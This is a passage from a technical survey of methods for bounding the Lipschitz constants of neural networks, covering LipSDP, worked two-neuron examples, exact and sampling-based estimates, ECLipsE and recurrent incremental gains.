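That smallest ρ never gives a worse bound than the product of the norms. To see this, set every multiplier to c = ‖W₂‖². Since |Δy|² ≤ c|Δw|², the left side of the condition is at least

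ρ|Δx|² − c|Δv|² + c|Δv − Δw|²,

and |Δv| is at most ‖W₁‖|Δx|. The choice ρ = ‖W₂‖²‖W₁‖² therefore works, and its square root is the product bound. The solver can only improve on it.

These bounds measure change in Euclidean length. Fazlyab and colleagues convert them to other norms with a factor that depends on the dimension. If the change to a 784-pixel image is measured by the largest change in any single pixel, the factor is √784 = 28, so a Euclidean bound L becomes 28L, which is valid but often loose.

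### Two ReLUs worked by hand

The two neurons in the network f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) both become active at x = 0, so f(x) is 0 for negative x and 2x for positive x, and its Lipschitz constant is 2.

As a network, f has incoming weights W₁ = (3, 1), written as a column, and outgoing weights W₂ = (1, −1), written as a row. Their norms are √10 and √2, so the product bound is √20 ≈ 4.47. This bound is too large because f could reach it only if the change leaving the hidden layer pointed along (1, −1), the direction W₂ stretches most. When both neurons are on, the change points along (3, 1), and its two components partly cancel in the subtraction.

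For LipSDP, take ρ = 9 and multipliers λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 3. The entries of the first row are then 9, −3·1 and −1·3. The lower right block is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 6, minus W₂ᵀW₂, whose rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This gives

```
M =  |  9   −3   −3 |
     | −3    1    1 |
     | −3    1    5 |
```

One can check by hand that M has no negative eigenvalue. Multiplying out shows that

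zᵀMz = (3Δx − Δw₁ − Δw₂)² + 4Δw₂²,

a sum of two squares. The certified bound is √9 = 3.

No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 3, because the values Δx = 1, Δw₁ = 3 and Δw₂ = 0 satisfy both neurons' inequalities and change the output by 3. In this case the steeper neuron is on and the other is off. The two inequalities allow this, although it never happens in f.

Several bounds of increasing quality lie between 4.47 and the true value:

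| Method | Bound for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 4.47 |
| Product bound after the best rescaling of the neurons | 4 |
| SDP with one multiplier shared by the layer | 3.24 |
| SDP with one multiplier per neuron | 3 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 2 |

The best rescaling changes the weights to W₁ = (√3, 1) and W₂ = (√3, −1), which both have norm 2. The two SDP values come from splitting the activation into a linear part and a remainder. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 equals v/2 plus a remainder with slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. The linear part contributes exactly half of |W₂W₁| = 2, which preserves the cancellation, and the remainder contributes half of a product bound. With a shared multiplier, the remainder contributes half of 4.47, for a total of 3.24. With separate multipliers, which have the same effect as the rescaling, it contributes half of 4, for a total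 of 3.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer both versions. LipSDP-Neuron has a multiplier for each neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which takes less computation but gives a looser bound. In the two-ReLU network, a shared multiplier has to be larger than 1. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) therefore makes a small mistake when it sets every multiplier to ½‖W₂‖² to show that the matrix condition always has a solution. That value is exactly 1 in this network, and no ρ is large enough. Any larger value works, so the conclusion is still right.

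Kuang and colleagues state the general pattern for a function σ(ax) − σ(cx) with a > c > 0. If we know only that the slopes of σ lie between −1 and 1, the best Lipschitz bound is a + c. If they lie between 0 and 1, it is a. If σ is the identity, it is a − c. For a = 3 and c = 1 these bounds are 4, 3 and 2, so knowing that the activation never decreases lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The reduction is smaller for smooth variants of ReLU such as GELU, whose slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. The worst combination of slopes then gives 3 × 1.13 + 0.13 ≈ 3.52. Fazlyab and colleagues state their theorem for slopes that are never negative, but the inequality behind it also holds when the lower slope bound α is negative.

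### What the biases decide

Shifting one of the neurons gives g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1). Between 0 and 1 only the steeper neuron is active, so g has slope 3. Beyond 1 both are active and the slope is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 3.

The networks f and g have the same weights, and the biases cancelled at the start of the derivation, so the matrix M and the bound are the same for both. The bound is exact for g but 50 per cent too large for f. No method that uses only the weights can give a tighter bound for f, because the same bound would have to hold for g.

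The gap can be much wider. Kuang and colleagues take an even number d of ReLU neurons, all with incoming weight 1, and let the outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, then for x between −1 and 1 only neurons with the same outgoing sign are active, and the slope has magnitude d/2. In both cases, the product bound is d and LipSDP with a multiplier per neuron gives d/2. The LipSDP bound is exact for the alternating biases but too large to be useful when they are equal. Kuang and colleagues build similar examples with tanh, where changing a neuron's bias moves the point at which it is steepest.

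In a deep network, this kind of loss can recur at every layer and grow exponentially with depth. Recovering it requires finding which neurons can be steep at the same input, which is the hard combinatorial part of the problem. Kuang and colleagues point to an October 2026 method by Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler that reduces the loss by running the SDP inside an exponential-time search.

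### Why each multiplier belongs to a single neuron

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate. Because all neurons share one activation function, they reasoned that the slope restriction should also relate different neurons to each other. They added a multiplier for every pair of neurons, which puts non-zero entries off the diagonal of Λ.

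Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this version is wrong. The underlying observation is sound for a single input. If neurons 1 and 2 receive v₁ and v₂, the points (v₁, σ(v₁)) and (v₂, σ(v₂)) lie on the same curve, so the line between them has a slope between 0 and 1. But a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, and the pairwise multiplier then needs the inequality

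(Δw₁ − Δw₂) ((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0.

This condition involves four points on the curve, and slope restriction does not imply it. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons receive 0 and 1 in one run and −1.5 and 0 in the other. Then Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δw = (0, 1), and the left side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

In the original proof, Fazlyab and colleagues misapply a lemma about one function acting on every entry. They first shift the activation so that each neuron's starting point v moves to the origin, which gives a function δ ↦ σ(v + δ) − σ(v) with the same slope limits. They then apply the lemma to the shifted functions, but these differ between neurons because each neuron has its own v, so the lemma does not apply.

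The consequences are not subtle. Pauli and colleagues give a network with two tanh neurons,

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which stays within 0.085 of the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons have the same incoming weight, so Δv₁ = Δv₂ for every pair of inputs, and the pairwise inequality becomes −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0. This forces Δw₁ = Δw₂, and the output is the difference of the two neurons plus a constant, so it "follows" that the output never changes. LipSDP-Network accordingly certifies any positive number as a Lipschitz bound, however small.

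Diagonal multipliers give a correct bound for the same network. With ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, M is the 3 by 3 matrix with rows (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, so the certified bound is 1, slightly above the true 0.93.

Fazlyab and colleagues had reported, as a strength of LipSDP-Network, that its bounds nearly matched a simple lower estimate, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. In the cosine network that product is 0, and the faulty bound is also 0. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer used only diagonal multipliers, so the correction does not affect them.

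### Depth as time

With more hidden layers the recipe stays the same: write one inequality per neuron, weight them, add them up and collect the result in a matrix. For two hidden layers it is

```
|   ρI       −W₁ᵀΛ₁         0        |
|  −Λ₁W₁      2Λ₁        −W₂ᵀΛ₂      |
|   0        −Λ₂W₂     2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃   |
```

The zeros appear because each activation inequality involves only a layer and the one before it. Each additional layer adds one row and one column of blocks, so the total number of rows in the matrix equals the number of inputs plus the number of hidden neurons. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses an equivalent form of this matrix, states that LipSDP gives the tightest bounds available in polynomial time but becomes impractical for deep and wide networks.

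*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) breaks up the large matrix by treating depth as time. Layer k becomes the dynamics at step k, and the activations after layer k become the state. This dynamical system is unusual because its update rule changes at every step, its number of state variables may change too, and it receives no outside input after the start. The tools of control theory still apply, most importantly the storage function.

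Run two copies of the network on different inputs, and let V_k be a non-negative function of the two states after layer k. Ask for three things:

- At the start, V₀ = ρ|Δx|².
- No layer increases the storage, so V_k ≤ V_{k−1} for every pair of states.
- At the end, V_N ≥ |Δy|².

The network receives no further input after x, so the storage cannot increase from one layer to the next. Chaining the inequalities gives |Δy|² ≤ V_N ≤ … ≤ V₀ = ρ|Δx|², so √ρ is again a Lipschitz bound.

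If V_k could be any function at all, this chain would give the exact Lipschitz constant. One would choose V_k to be the squared output difference that the remaining layers are going to produce. Such a function is as complicated as the rest of the network, so Pauli and colleagues restrict V_k to quadratic functions, V_k = ΔᵀX_kΔ, where Δ is the difference between the two states and X_k is a symmetric matrix. A hidden layer with weights W then has to satisfy

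```
|  X_{k−1}     −WᵀΛ     |
|  −ΛW       2Λ − X_k   |   has no negative eigenvalue,
```

and the linear output layer has to satisfy the simpler condition that X_{N−1} − W_NᵀW_N has none. The block matrix is the one from the single hidden layer with X_{k−1} in place of ρI and X_k in place of W₂ᵀW₂. Each condition involves only one layer's weights and the two storage matrices on either side of it.

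For the two-ReLU network with multipliers 1 and 3, a storage function that works after the hidden layer is

V₁ = Δw₁² − 2Δw₁Δw₂ + 5Δw₂².

Start with an input difference of 1, so that V₀ = 9, and follow it through:

| Neurons on | (Δw₁, Δw₂) | V₀ | V₁ | \|Δy\|² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (3, 1) | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| only the steeper one | (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| only the flatter one | (0, 1) | 9 | 5 | 1 |

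The numbers never rise from left to right. In the middle row they stay the same, so ρ cannot be smaller than 9.

Allowing only storage functions of the form V_k = c_k|Δ|², which treat all directions alike, gives the product bound. In the example, c₁ has to be ‖W₂‖² = 2 and c₀ has to be 2 × 10 = 20. The difference (3, 1) then has a storage value of 20, though it changes the output by only 2. A general quadratic function can assign a low value to directions that later layers cancel.

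Splitting the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones does not weaken the bound. Pauli and colleagues prove, by eliminating one block of the large matrix at a time, that suitable X_k exist whenever the large condition holds. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had already used the matrix's pattern of zeros to split it, and also obtained bounds identical to LipSDP's. The split introduces the X_k as extra unknowns, so for shallow networks a solver can be faster on the single large matrix. A related method, ECLipsE, goes through the network once from the input and fixes each layer's multipliers before moving on to the next. This is faster still, but it sets the early multipliers without accounting for all the later layers, so the bound can be larger.

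### Convolutions, pooling and residual connections

A chain of conditions is easy to extend because a new type of layer needs only its own rule for passing storage along. Convolutional layers are linear, like fully connected ones, but they have additional useful structure. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along a signal or across an image. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest writing the layer as an ordinary weight matrix that repeats the kernel in every row, which is correct but makes the matrix enormous for images.

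Pauli and colleagues treat the convolution as a small dynamical system with a memory of recent inputs. Take the kernel (1, −1), which computes the difference between neighbouring entries of a signal:

y[i] = u[i] − u[i−1].

The state is the previous entry, u[i−1]. Because the layer is linear, differences between two signals obey the same equation, so it is enough to bound the response to a single signal. For every i,

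4u[i]² − y[i]² = 2u[i]² − 2u[i−1]² + (u[i] + u[i−1])².

Summing this along the signal, starting from u[−1] = 0, cancels the terms 2u[i]² and −2u[i−1]² except for one non-negative term at the end. The total energy of y is therefore at most 4 times that of u, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Alternating signals 1, −1, 1, −1, … come arbitrarily close to this bound as their length grows. The function 2u² is a second storage function, which tracks position along the signal, as V_k tracks depth in the network. With it, a 2 by 2 matrix condition covers signals of any length.

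An image needs two such memories, one running down and one running across. Pauli and colleagues note that their condition is exact for one-dimensional convolutions, given the form of V_k that they allow, but may be loose in two dimensions. They also use the same storage matrix at every pixel and analyse the image as part of an infinite grid padded with zeros. Writing out the full matrix avoids these sources of looseness but takes a lot of computation.

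Pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches, are simpler. Averaging over separate 2-by-2-pixel patches has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it is enough that X_{k−1} equals a quarter of X_k. Taking the maximum over separate patches has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and requires diagonal storage matrices, because the maximum may be at a different pixel in each channel.

Some activations act on several neurons jointly. MaxMin, for example, sorts neurons in pairs, so each output depends on two inputs and the single-neuron inequality doesn't apply. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives inequalities for the whole sorted group, which replace the slope restriction in the matrix condition.

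A residual layer adds its input to the output of a small network:

y = u + W₂σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂.

The rule for sums gives a bound of 1 + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, which is always at least 1 and treats the two paths as if they could only reinforce each other. Keeping them in one quadratic expression allows them to cancel. The storage condition for the layer is that

```
|   X_{k−1} − X_k          −W₁ᵀΛ − X_kW₂     |
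|  −ΛW₁ − W₂ᵀX_k         2Λ − W₂ᵀX_kW₂       |
```

has no negative eigenvalue. The layer y = u − 2·ReLU(u) shows the difference. The rule for sums gives 3. But y is just −|u|, whose constant is 1, and the quadratic argument finds exactly that. If Δw is the change in the ReLU's output, then

Δu² − Δy² = Δu² − (Δu − 2Δw)² = 4Δw(Δu − Δw),

and the right side is 4 times the slope-restriction inequality, so it is never negative. Some networks with a built-in bound use residual layers of this form, with the size of the subtracted term chosen so that the cancellation always holds.

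## How close do the computed bounds come to the true value?

The SDP's best bound for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) was 3, while the graph shows that the true constant is 2. A network with hundreds of inputs can't be graphed, and its true constant is usually unknown. To judge how loose a bound is, one has to compute the constant exactly, where that is feasible, or compare the upper bound with a lower bound.

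### What NP-hardness rules out

Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) notes that this is true even for two-layer ReLU networks, which have a single hidden layer. Unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

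*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a guaranteed factor of less than 22/21, or about 4.8 per cent, is NP-hard, including for networks with a single input. The proof converts MAX-2SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values for n variables to satisfy as many two-variable conditions as possible, into the problem of finding a network's steepest slope. One input is enough because two ReLU neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and n such layers produce 2ⁿ straight pieces, as many as there are ways to choose n truth values.

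Both hardness results concern the worst case, and the Lipschitz constant of a particular network can be easy to compute. With one input and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches on or off at one point at most. These points cut the line into at most n + 1 pieces, and one can compute the slope of each. The hardness results also do not rule out upper bounds with no guarantee of closeness, such as the product bound and LipSDP.

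### Exact computation for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear on any region of inputs where the same neurons stay on. Its Jacobian there, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, is

W_N D_{N−1} W_{N−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over all the on-off patterns that occur on some region. A network with 192 hidden neurons has 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, conceivable patterns, so an exact method has to avoid listing them.

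Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's input v always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output w = ReLU(v) then satisfies four linear inequalities:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·a, w ≤ v − l(1 − a).

The inequalities force w = v when a = 1 and w = 0 when a = 0. Similar inequalities describe the slopes, since each a either passes a slope on or blocks it. A general-purpose solver can look for the input and pattern of a values with the steepest slope. These methods need the limits l and u, so they usually work on a bounded set of inputs, such as a box. Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis (2020) built the best-known program of this kind, LipMIP, for norms that keep the problem linear. The Euclidean norm makes the problem quadratic and harder to solve.

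Such solvers usually use branch and bound, which can also be used on its own. It picks a neuron, splits the problem into the case where the neuron is on and the case where it is off, and computes an upper bound on the slope for each. If the bound for a case is below a slope already found elsewhere, that case can be discarded. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), one split is enough. If the steeper neuron is on, x is positive, so the other neuron is on too and the slope is 2. If the steeper neuron is off, both are off and the slope is 0, so the exact constant is 2. The SDP gave 3 because it allowed the steeper neuron to be on alone.

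Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler combined the two approaches in October 2026, in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. Control engineers use a linear fractional transformation to write a system as a linear part connected in a loop to its nonlinear elements, which in a network are the activations. LipSDP keeps only the difference between two runs of the network. A description that keeps both runs can also record where each neuron is on its activation curve, which depends on the biases. The method can therefore recover some of the accuracy that LipSDP loses, but its search takes exponential time, as Kuang and colleagues note.

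In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) tested how large a network different methods could handle in 60 seconds, using untrained ReLU networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer. LipMIP handled up to 3 hidden layers (192 neurons) using five processor cores, and LipSDP handled up to 9 (576 neurons) using one core. More time would raise both limits, but each added neuron can double the number of cases an exact method must consider. Networks in practical use are far larger than these.

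### Searching for the worst pair of inputs

Any two inputs p and q give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, namely the ratio

r = |g(p) − g(q)| / |p − q|.

Gradient ascent searches for a pair of inputs, p and q, that makes the ratio r large. It uses backpropagation, as in training, to compute how r changes with each entry of p and q, then moves both inputs a small step in the direction that raises r. If an input leaves the permitted region, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The search takes many steps from each of many starting pairs, and the largest ratio it finds is the observed sensitivity.

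The search can get stuck. For example, the function g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 3 between 0 and 1 and slope 2 beyond 1. If the search starts with the inputs 2 and 4, the ratio is 2 and small moves don't change it, so the search makes no progress. If it starts with 0.5 and 4, the ratio is 2.14, and moving the larger input towards 1 raises the ratio steadily to the true constant, 3.

One can also let the two inputs merge and maximise the norm of the Jacobian at a single point. Luo and colleagues did this with Adam, a standard training algorithm, to check their table of activation constants. Such a search is very reliable for a function of one variable, but in a ReLU network the Jacobian is constant on each linear region, so its gradient doesn't show where a steeper region lies. Nazarov and colleagues instead sample the Jacobian at random points. They repeatedly divide the input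 region and draw more samples from the parts that look most promising. With 50,000 samples their estimates stayed close to LipMIP's exact values on untrained networks, and the method reached 11 hidden layers within the 60 seconds. Many of their tests used only two input variables, though, and with 784 pixels, halving the range of each pixel once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ subregions.

Automatic differentiation can return a wrong slope at points where a ReLU switches. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero everywhere, but software that assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at the origin returns a slope of −1 for this function at x = 0. A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant based on that slope would be false. Dividing the change in output by the distance between two distinct inputs avoids this error.

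*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the search to check an assumption in its theory, that the network's Lipschitz constant stays bounded as problems get longer. Flow matching trains the network to output a velocity that gradually turns noise into data. Gradient ascent was run around states on 30 test trajectories at each problem length. As problems got longer, the ratios of output change to input change that it found rose at first and then levelled off at around 400, with a maximum of 580. At a ratio of 580, an input change of 0.01 would change the velocity by 5.8. The largest velocity norm observed was below 10, so the network is very steep in places. The levelling off supports the assumption but cannot prove it, because the search may miss steeper places at every length.

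The true Lipschitz constant lies between the largest sensitivity observed and the certified bound. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), a search finds 2 and LipSDP certifies 3, so the bound is at most 50 per cent too large. When the two numbers are close, both are accurate, but a wide gap is harder to interpret. On a network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, which was too large for LipMIP to finish, Nazarov and colleagues found LipSDP's bound at least 356 per cent above their sampled estimate. They conclude that LipSDP is very loose, but without an exact value, some of that gap could be sampling error. Some may also come from the choice of norm, since LipSDP's bound is Euclidean and their basic sampling algorithm uses a different norm.

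### How loose the bounds are in practice

Kuang and colleagues collected reports of the product bound being too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. The larger figure comes from Fazlyab and colleagues' original LipSDP paper. A moderate overestimate in each layer can produce errors this large, since 60 per cent per layer compounds to more than 10²⁰ over 100 layers.

The bounds are closer to the true value for shallow networks. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to at least 97 per cent test accuracy, then computed three upper bounds.

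| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three layers' norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling the neurons | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

They expected the full LipSDP to take several times as long as ECLipsE. The product bound is at least 49 per cent too large, since the true Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 17.88. The experiment included neither an exact computation nor a search, so how far the constant lies below 17.88 is unknown.

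Networks built by hand can have a known Lipschitz constant. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests several bounds on networks that approximate x² by subtracting finer and finer zigzags from a straight line. The zigzag has more than one representation as a ReLU network, and a bound can depend on the representation as much as on the function itself. The best bound in the comparison was exact for one representation. For another, it grew linearly with the network's depth, while all the other bounds grew exponentially.

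### Where the looseness comes from

Kuang and colleagues trace the looseness of the product bound to four sources. The first is neurons that never respond. A neuron is dead if its input stays in a flat part of the activation function whatever the network receives, so its large weights count towards the bound but have no effect on the output. Detecting this can be difficult. Consider

z = 1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 2)),

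where y is the output of an earlier neuron. If y is below 2, z is constant at a million, and if y is above 3, z is constant at 0. Only between 2 and 3 does z respond to y, and there its slope is −1,000,000. The network's sensitivity may therefore depend entirely on whether any input can bring y into that window. Answering such questions in general is itself NP-hard.

Biases create a similar problem even when every neuron is active. LipSDP's bound must hold for every choice of biases, which for a ReLU or tanh layer can make it too large by an amount proportional to the number of neurons. With sine activations, the relative error can be infinite. The sum sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but changing the second bias from π to 0 gives 2 sin(x), which has a constant of 2. Any bound that ignores the biases must therefore be at least 2 for both functions.

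Poorly scaled neurons are easier to deal with, since rescaling them changes a ReLU network's product bound but not its function. For the MNIST network, using an ordinary optimiser to find the scale factors with the smallest product closed 54 per cent of the gap between the product bound and ECLipsE's bound, in about a tenth of the time. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gains nothing from rescaling, because its multipliers already adjust for scale. Kuang and colleagues add that the remaining gap nearly disappears in some other settings, such as when an adaptive optimiser trains the network.

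The product bound can also be loose when weight matrices are ill-conditioned, meaning that they stretch some directions much more than others. The matrix with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 10 and leaves the length of those along (1, −1) unchanged. If the next layer applies the inverse matrix, the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The norms of the two matrices are 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10. Rescaling individual neurons does not help here, because the stretched direction involves both neurons equally.

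### Why penalising the product bound can tighten it

Kuang and colleagues studied this last effect in a deep network without activations whose layers must multiply to the identity matrix. They proved that the product bound equals the true constant, 1, only if every layer stretches all directions equally. These weights also have the smallest product bound of any that produce the identity, so minimising the bound without changing the function makes the bound exact.

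Kuang and colleagues argue that something similar happens in real networks. A network with more weights than it needs can represent nearly the same function in many ways. If training adds a multiple of the product bound to the loss, it can move towards weights with a smaller bound without losing accuracy. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson had already observed in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that a product bound became tight when training favoured a smaller bound. The proof covers only linear networks, and Kuang and colleagues call their analysis semi-rigorous. A penalty could still leave dead neurons or unfavourable biases in a ReLU network.

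*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (November 2026) shows that ReLU networks with a tight product bound exist. It proves that ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have norm at most 1 can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 to any accuracy on a closed, bounded set of inputs. The product bound of such a network is at most 1. If the target function's constant is exactly 1, a close enough approximation must also have a constant near 1, so its product bound is nearly exact. The theorem does not limit how wide or deep the network has to be, and it does not show that training would find it.

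### Faster semidefinite programs

For networks that someone has already trained, the choice is often between a loose product bound and an SDP that takes too long. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, write that LipSDP's cost grows exponentially with depth. This overstates the problem, since the matrix grows in proportion to the number of neurons and solvers take polynomial time, but the cost still rises steeply. Their earlier method, ECLipsE, replaces the single large matrix with a recursion. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, it starts from M₀ = I and computes

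M_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k

for each hidden layer k, where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers. The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ. Apart from a scale factor, M_k is the matrix of the quadratic storage function after layer k.

If the multipliers were the best possible for the whole network, this recursion would give LipSDP's bound. ECLipsE instead chooses Λ_k with a small SDP that involves only W_k, W_{k+1} and M_{k−1}. This gives the best bound for the network cut off after W_{k+1}, given the earlier choices. ECLipsE-Fast uses a single multiplier per layer and has a formula for it,

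λ_k = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ),

so it needs no SDP at all.

For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), the only hidden layer is also the last one, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP, which is 3. The fast version sets λ₁ = 2/10 = 0.2. The matrix M₁ then has rows (0.11, −0.03) and (−0.03, 0.19), and the bound is √12 ≈ 3.46. This is looser than the 3.24 from an SDP with one shared multiplier, but tighter than the product bound of 4.47.

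*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) compares the methods for use on deep networks. ECLipsE keeps only a fixed number of matrices at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth, and in experiments its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The running time of ECLipsE-Fast hardly changes with depth, but its bounds are usually looser. ECLipsE still needs a lot of computation for wide networks, because each small SDP grows with the width of the layers it covers.

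The original ECLipsE requires activations whose lowest slope is 0. Xu and Sivaranjani removed this restriction in ECLipsE-Gen, a family of methods that allows each neuron its own slope limits. Its formula-only version still requires that each neuron's slope never changes sign. They say almost all common activations satisfy this, but GELU and Swish do not, so networks with those activations need one of the versions that solve small SDPs.

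### Bounds over a small region of inputs

With separate slope limits for each neuron, a bound can take into account where the network's inputs lie. Suppose only inputs within a distance δ of a point c matter. If a neuron's input changes by at most L times the change in the network's input, then the neuron's input stays within Lδ of its value at c. The activation's slope may vary much less over that range than it does overall. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 0.5 and 1.5 has slopes between 0.18 and 0.79 instead of between 0 and 1. A ReLU neuron has a slope of exactly 1 if its input stays positive and exactly 0 if its input stays negative.

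Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local builds this into the recursion. At each layer, the method uses M_{k−1} to compute a value of L for every neuron. From L it gets a range for the neuron, and from the range it gets tighter slope limits, which it uses to compute M_k. They prove that narrowing the slope limits never worsens the best bound from the full SDP. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses an SDP with narrowed ReLU slopes in the same way, for a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid.

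In the two-ReLU network, if inputs are within δ of x = 1 and δ is less than 1, x stays positive, both neurons stay on, and the local bound is 3 − 1 = 2, which is exact. Once δ exceeds 1, the slope limits allow each neuron to be on or off independently, so the bound returns to 3 although the true constant is still 2. In a deep network, the overestimate can grow from layer to layer, because an overestimate in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which loosens the slope limits there.

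As δ shrinks towards zero, each neuron's slope limits usually converge to a single value, and the network behaves like a linear map whose Lipschitz constant is the norm of its Jacobian at c. Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments confirm this, since their bounds on very small regions come close to the Jacobian norm computed by automatic differentiation. Kuang and colleagues note that on small enough regions the constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time. NP-hardness doesn't prevent this because no neuron has to switch there. But a local bound doesn't cover pairs of inputs outside its region, so each new point c needs its own calculation.

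## When does a recurrent network have a finite incremental gain?

A recurrent network has a finite incremental gain if every step shrinks the difference between two states by some factor ρ below 1, and a change in the input moves the next state by at most b times its size. Run two copies from the same starting state on different inputs, and let Δx and Δu be the differences between their states and inputs. Then

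|Δx⁺| ≤ ρ|Δx| + b|Δu|.

Applying this inequality at every earlier step gives

|Δx(t)| ≤ b|Δu(t−1)| + ρb|Δu(t−2)| + ρ²b|Δu(t−3)| + …

The right side is a filter like y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + u(t), with ρ in place of 0.9. Its coefficients sum to b(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = b/(1 − ρ), so the incremental gain from input to state is at most b/(1 − ρ) in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. For an output y = Cx + Du, the bound becomes ‖C‖b/(1 − ρ) + ‖D‖. If the two copies start from different states, the right side has an extra term ρᵗ|Δx(0)|, which decays to zero.

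In the classical network x⁺ = σ(Wx + Uu), with or without a bias, we can take ρ = ‖W‖ and b = ‖U‖ if the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the gain is finite whenever the spectral norm ‖W‖ is below 1. An activation with a larger Lipschitz constant requires smaller weights. For GELU, whose constant is 1.13, ‖W‖ must be below 0.885.

No bound that uses only ρ and b can be smaller than b/(1 − ρ), because the gain of the neuron x⁺ = tanh(ρx + bu) comes arbitrarily close to this value when the input is small and constant for a long time.

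### As ρ approaches 1

The bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, because each input affects the state for longer. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, worked out how much longer. Suppose that no input exceeds M in size and that the zero state stays at zero without input. The state then never exceeds bM/(1 − ρ), and k steps later its remaining effect is at most ρᵏ times that. To know the current state to within ε, it is enough to know the last

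k ≥ log( bM / ((1 − ρ)ε) ) / log(1/ρ)

inputs. With b = M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| ρ | Gain bound | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

At ρ = 1 the argument gives no finite bound, and some systems have none, such as the running total x⁺ = x + u. When ρ is above 1, the inequality still bounds the difference over a fixed number of steps, but the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. With ρ = 1.1, it is about 138,000 times b after 100 steps.

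A network that fails this test can still have a small gain, because the factor ρ describes the worst pair of states and depends on how one measures the distance between them.

### Measuring distance differently

Consider two neurons:

x₁⁺ = tanh(0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + u₁),
x₂⁺ = tanh(0.5x₂ + u₂).

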